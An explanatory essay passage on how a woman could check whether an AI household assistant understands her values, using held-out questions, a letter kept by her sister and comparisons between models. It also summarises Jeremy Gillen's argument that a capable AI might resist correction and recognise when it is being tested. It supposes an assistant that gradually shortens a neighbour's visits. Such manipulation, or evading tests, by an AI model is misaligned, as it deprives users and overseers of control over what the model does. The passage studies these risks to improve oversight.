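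The commenter also suggested a way to study whether reflection converges. Researchers could survey people in detail, take them on a retreat to think about their moral views, and record their final views. They could then repeat this with a second group and see whether people's first answers predicted their final ones. If so, people's final views would depend at least partly on their initial ones.

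### Different starting points

The woman can run a smaller version of this test. One assistant starts from an account that puts safety first, and another from one that puts independence first. Only one runs her household, while the other sees the same events and records what it would have done. If their recommendations still differ after six months, she can list the points on which the starting account still matters.

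If they agree, she has learned less. In the toy model with fresh error of 0.04, starting errors of 0.05 and 0.35 both end at 0.1. Two assistants built on the same language model may also share assumptions that are missing from both accounts. Because only one of them is running her life, she can't learn from the test what she would have come to want under the other.

### Judgements kept out of training

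The collapse of the reasoning models was visible only in questions that the researchers had kept out of training. The woman's withheld answers can test the revised account in the same way, if she has enough of them. Suppose she answers 50 new yes-or-no questions, and the old account predicts 35 of her answers while the revised one predicts 40. Suppose also that the two accounts disagree on 15 questions, so that the revised one is right on 10 of those and the old one on 5. If the accounts were equally good, the revised one would do at least this well on those 15 questions about 15 per cent of the time. With 200 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 20, and one at least that favourable would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

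She also has to replace the questions after using them to choose between accounts. Suppose the assistant tries 20 revisions, each with a 70 per cent chance of predicting any given answer. If their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 82 per cent on a set of 50 questions. The extra 12 points are due to luck, so its expected score on the next 50 questions is still 70 per cent.

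The questions should test how accurate the account is, as well as whether it beats its rivals. The assistant with only two accounts of the woman was 99.9 per cent confident that she was sociable, because the other account was worse. Checking the sociable account against her behaviour would have shown that it predicted she would accept 90 invitations in 100, when she accepted 60.

### People outside the loop

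She can't use her held-back answers to tell whether the assistant has changed her, because she gives them now, after any change would have happened. She needs evidence from before the assistant arrived, or from people it doesn't influence. On the first day, she might write a letter describing a good week and some changes she would never want, and give it to her sister to keep. A year later, they can compare the letter with an actual week.

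They should look at the change over the whole year, not just the latest month. Suppose the assistant shortens her neighbour's visits by five minutes every month, and each time she agrees that five minutes hardly matters. After twelve months, a visit that used to last 90 minutes lasts 30. She agreed to each cut, but she might well have refused to lose the whole hour at once.

A difference between the letter and her present life doesn't prove a mistake, since she may have made new friends or found that she likes being driven. While the assistant is out of the room, her sister can ask why she changed her mind and see whether she mentions something that happened to her or repeats the assistant's reasons.

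### Disagreement between models

She can also compare assistants that learned about her from different evidence, such as her diary and her conversations. If two assistants give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 30 per cent of such questions, their average error rate is at least 15 per cent, and she can find this out without answering any of the questions herself. Agreement doesn't show that their error rate is low, because two assistants that always agree could both be wrong every time.

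Training one assistant to minimise its disagreements with another would make even this check useless, much as rewarding a model for agreeing with itself did in the reasoning experiments.

### Tests in easy conditions

All of these checks take place in ordinary weeks, and an account that passes them may fail in unusual ones. Jeremy Gillen makes this objection to Christiano's picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI designers to someone building a cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. Leaks and poor steering will show up quickly, and the builder can fix them. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the visible faults are gone, the builder learns nothing more from lake tests and needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

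For an AI system, the storm might come after it has done large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen adds that the easiest way to fix a fault in a model is to train the model on examples of the fault. The fault then disappears from the tests, but nobody knows whether the training removed its cause or only taught the model to pass. Slower testing doesn't solve this, he argues, because a capable system that has found a reason to resist correction may also know when people are testing it.

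Defenders of gradual testing reply that better tools for inspecting models still improve the odds, as does every fault found and fixed. Gillen agrees, but thinks the benefit runs out quickly and that corrigibility is almost certain to fail under the later conditions. He bases that estimate on working through ways a hypothetical system could pass every test and still go wrong, and he admits that this could overstate the risk. The ship builder's problem doesn't depend on the estimate, because a record of good behaviour is evidence about conditions like those in which it was collected.

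The woman can widen those conditions a little. She could spend a fortnight at her sister's, where the assistant doesn't know the house or the neighbours, and see whether it still understands what she wants. She could have it plan for a broken wrist or a bereavement before either happens, and tell it what it got wrong. When it makes a mistake, she can test whether it applies her correction to a different case. If she has told it not to let the physiotherapist in without asking her, she can check whether it also asks when the gas engineer comes to the door.
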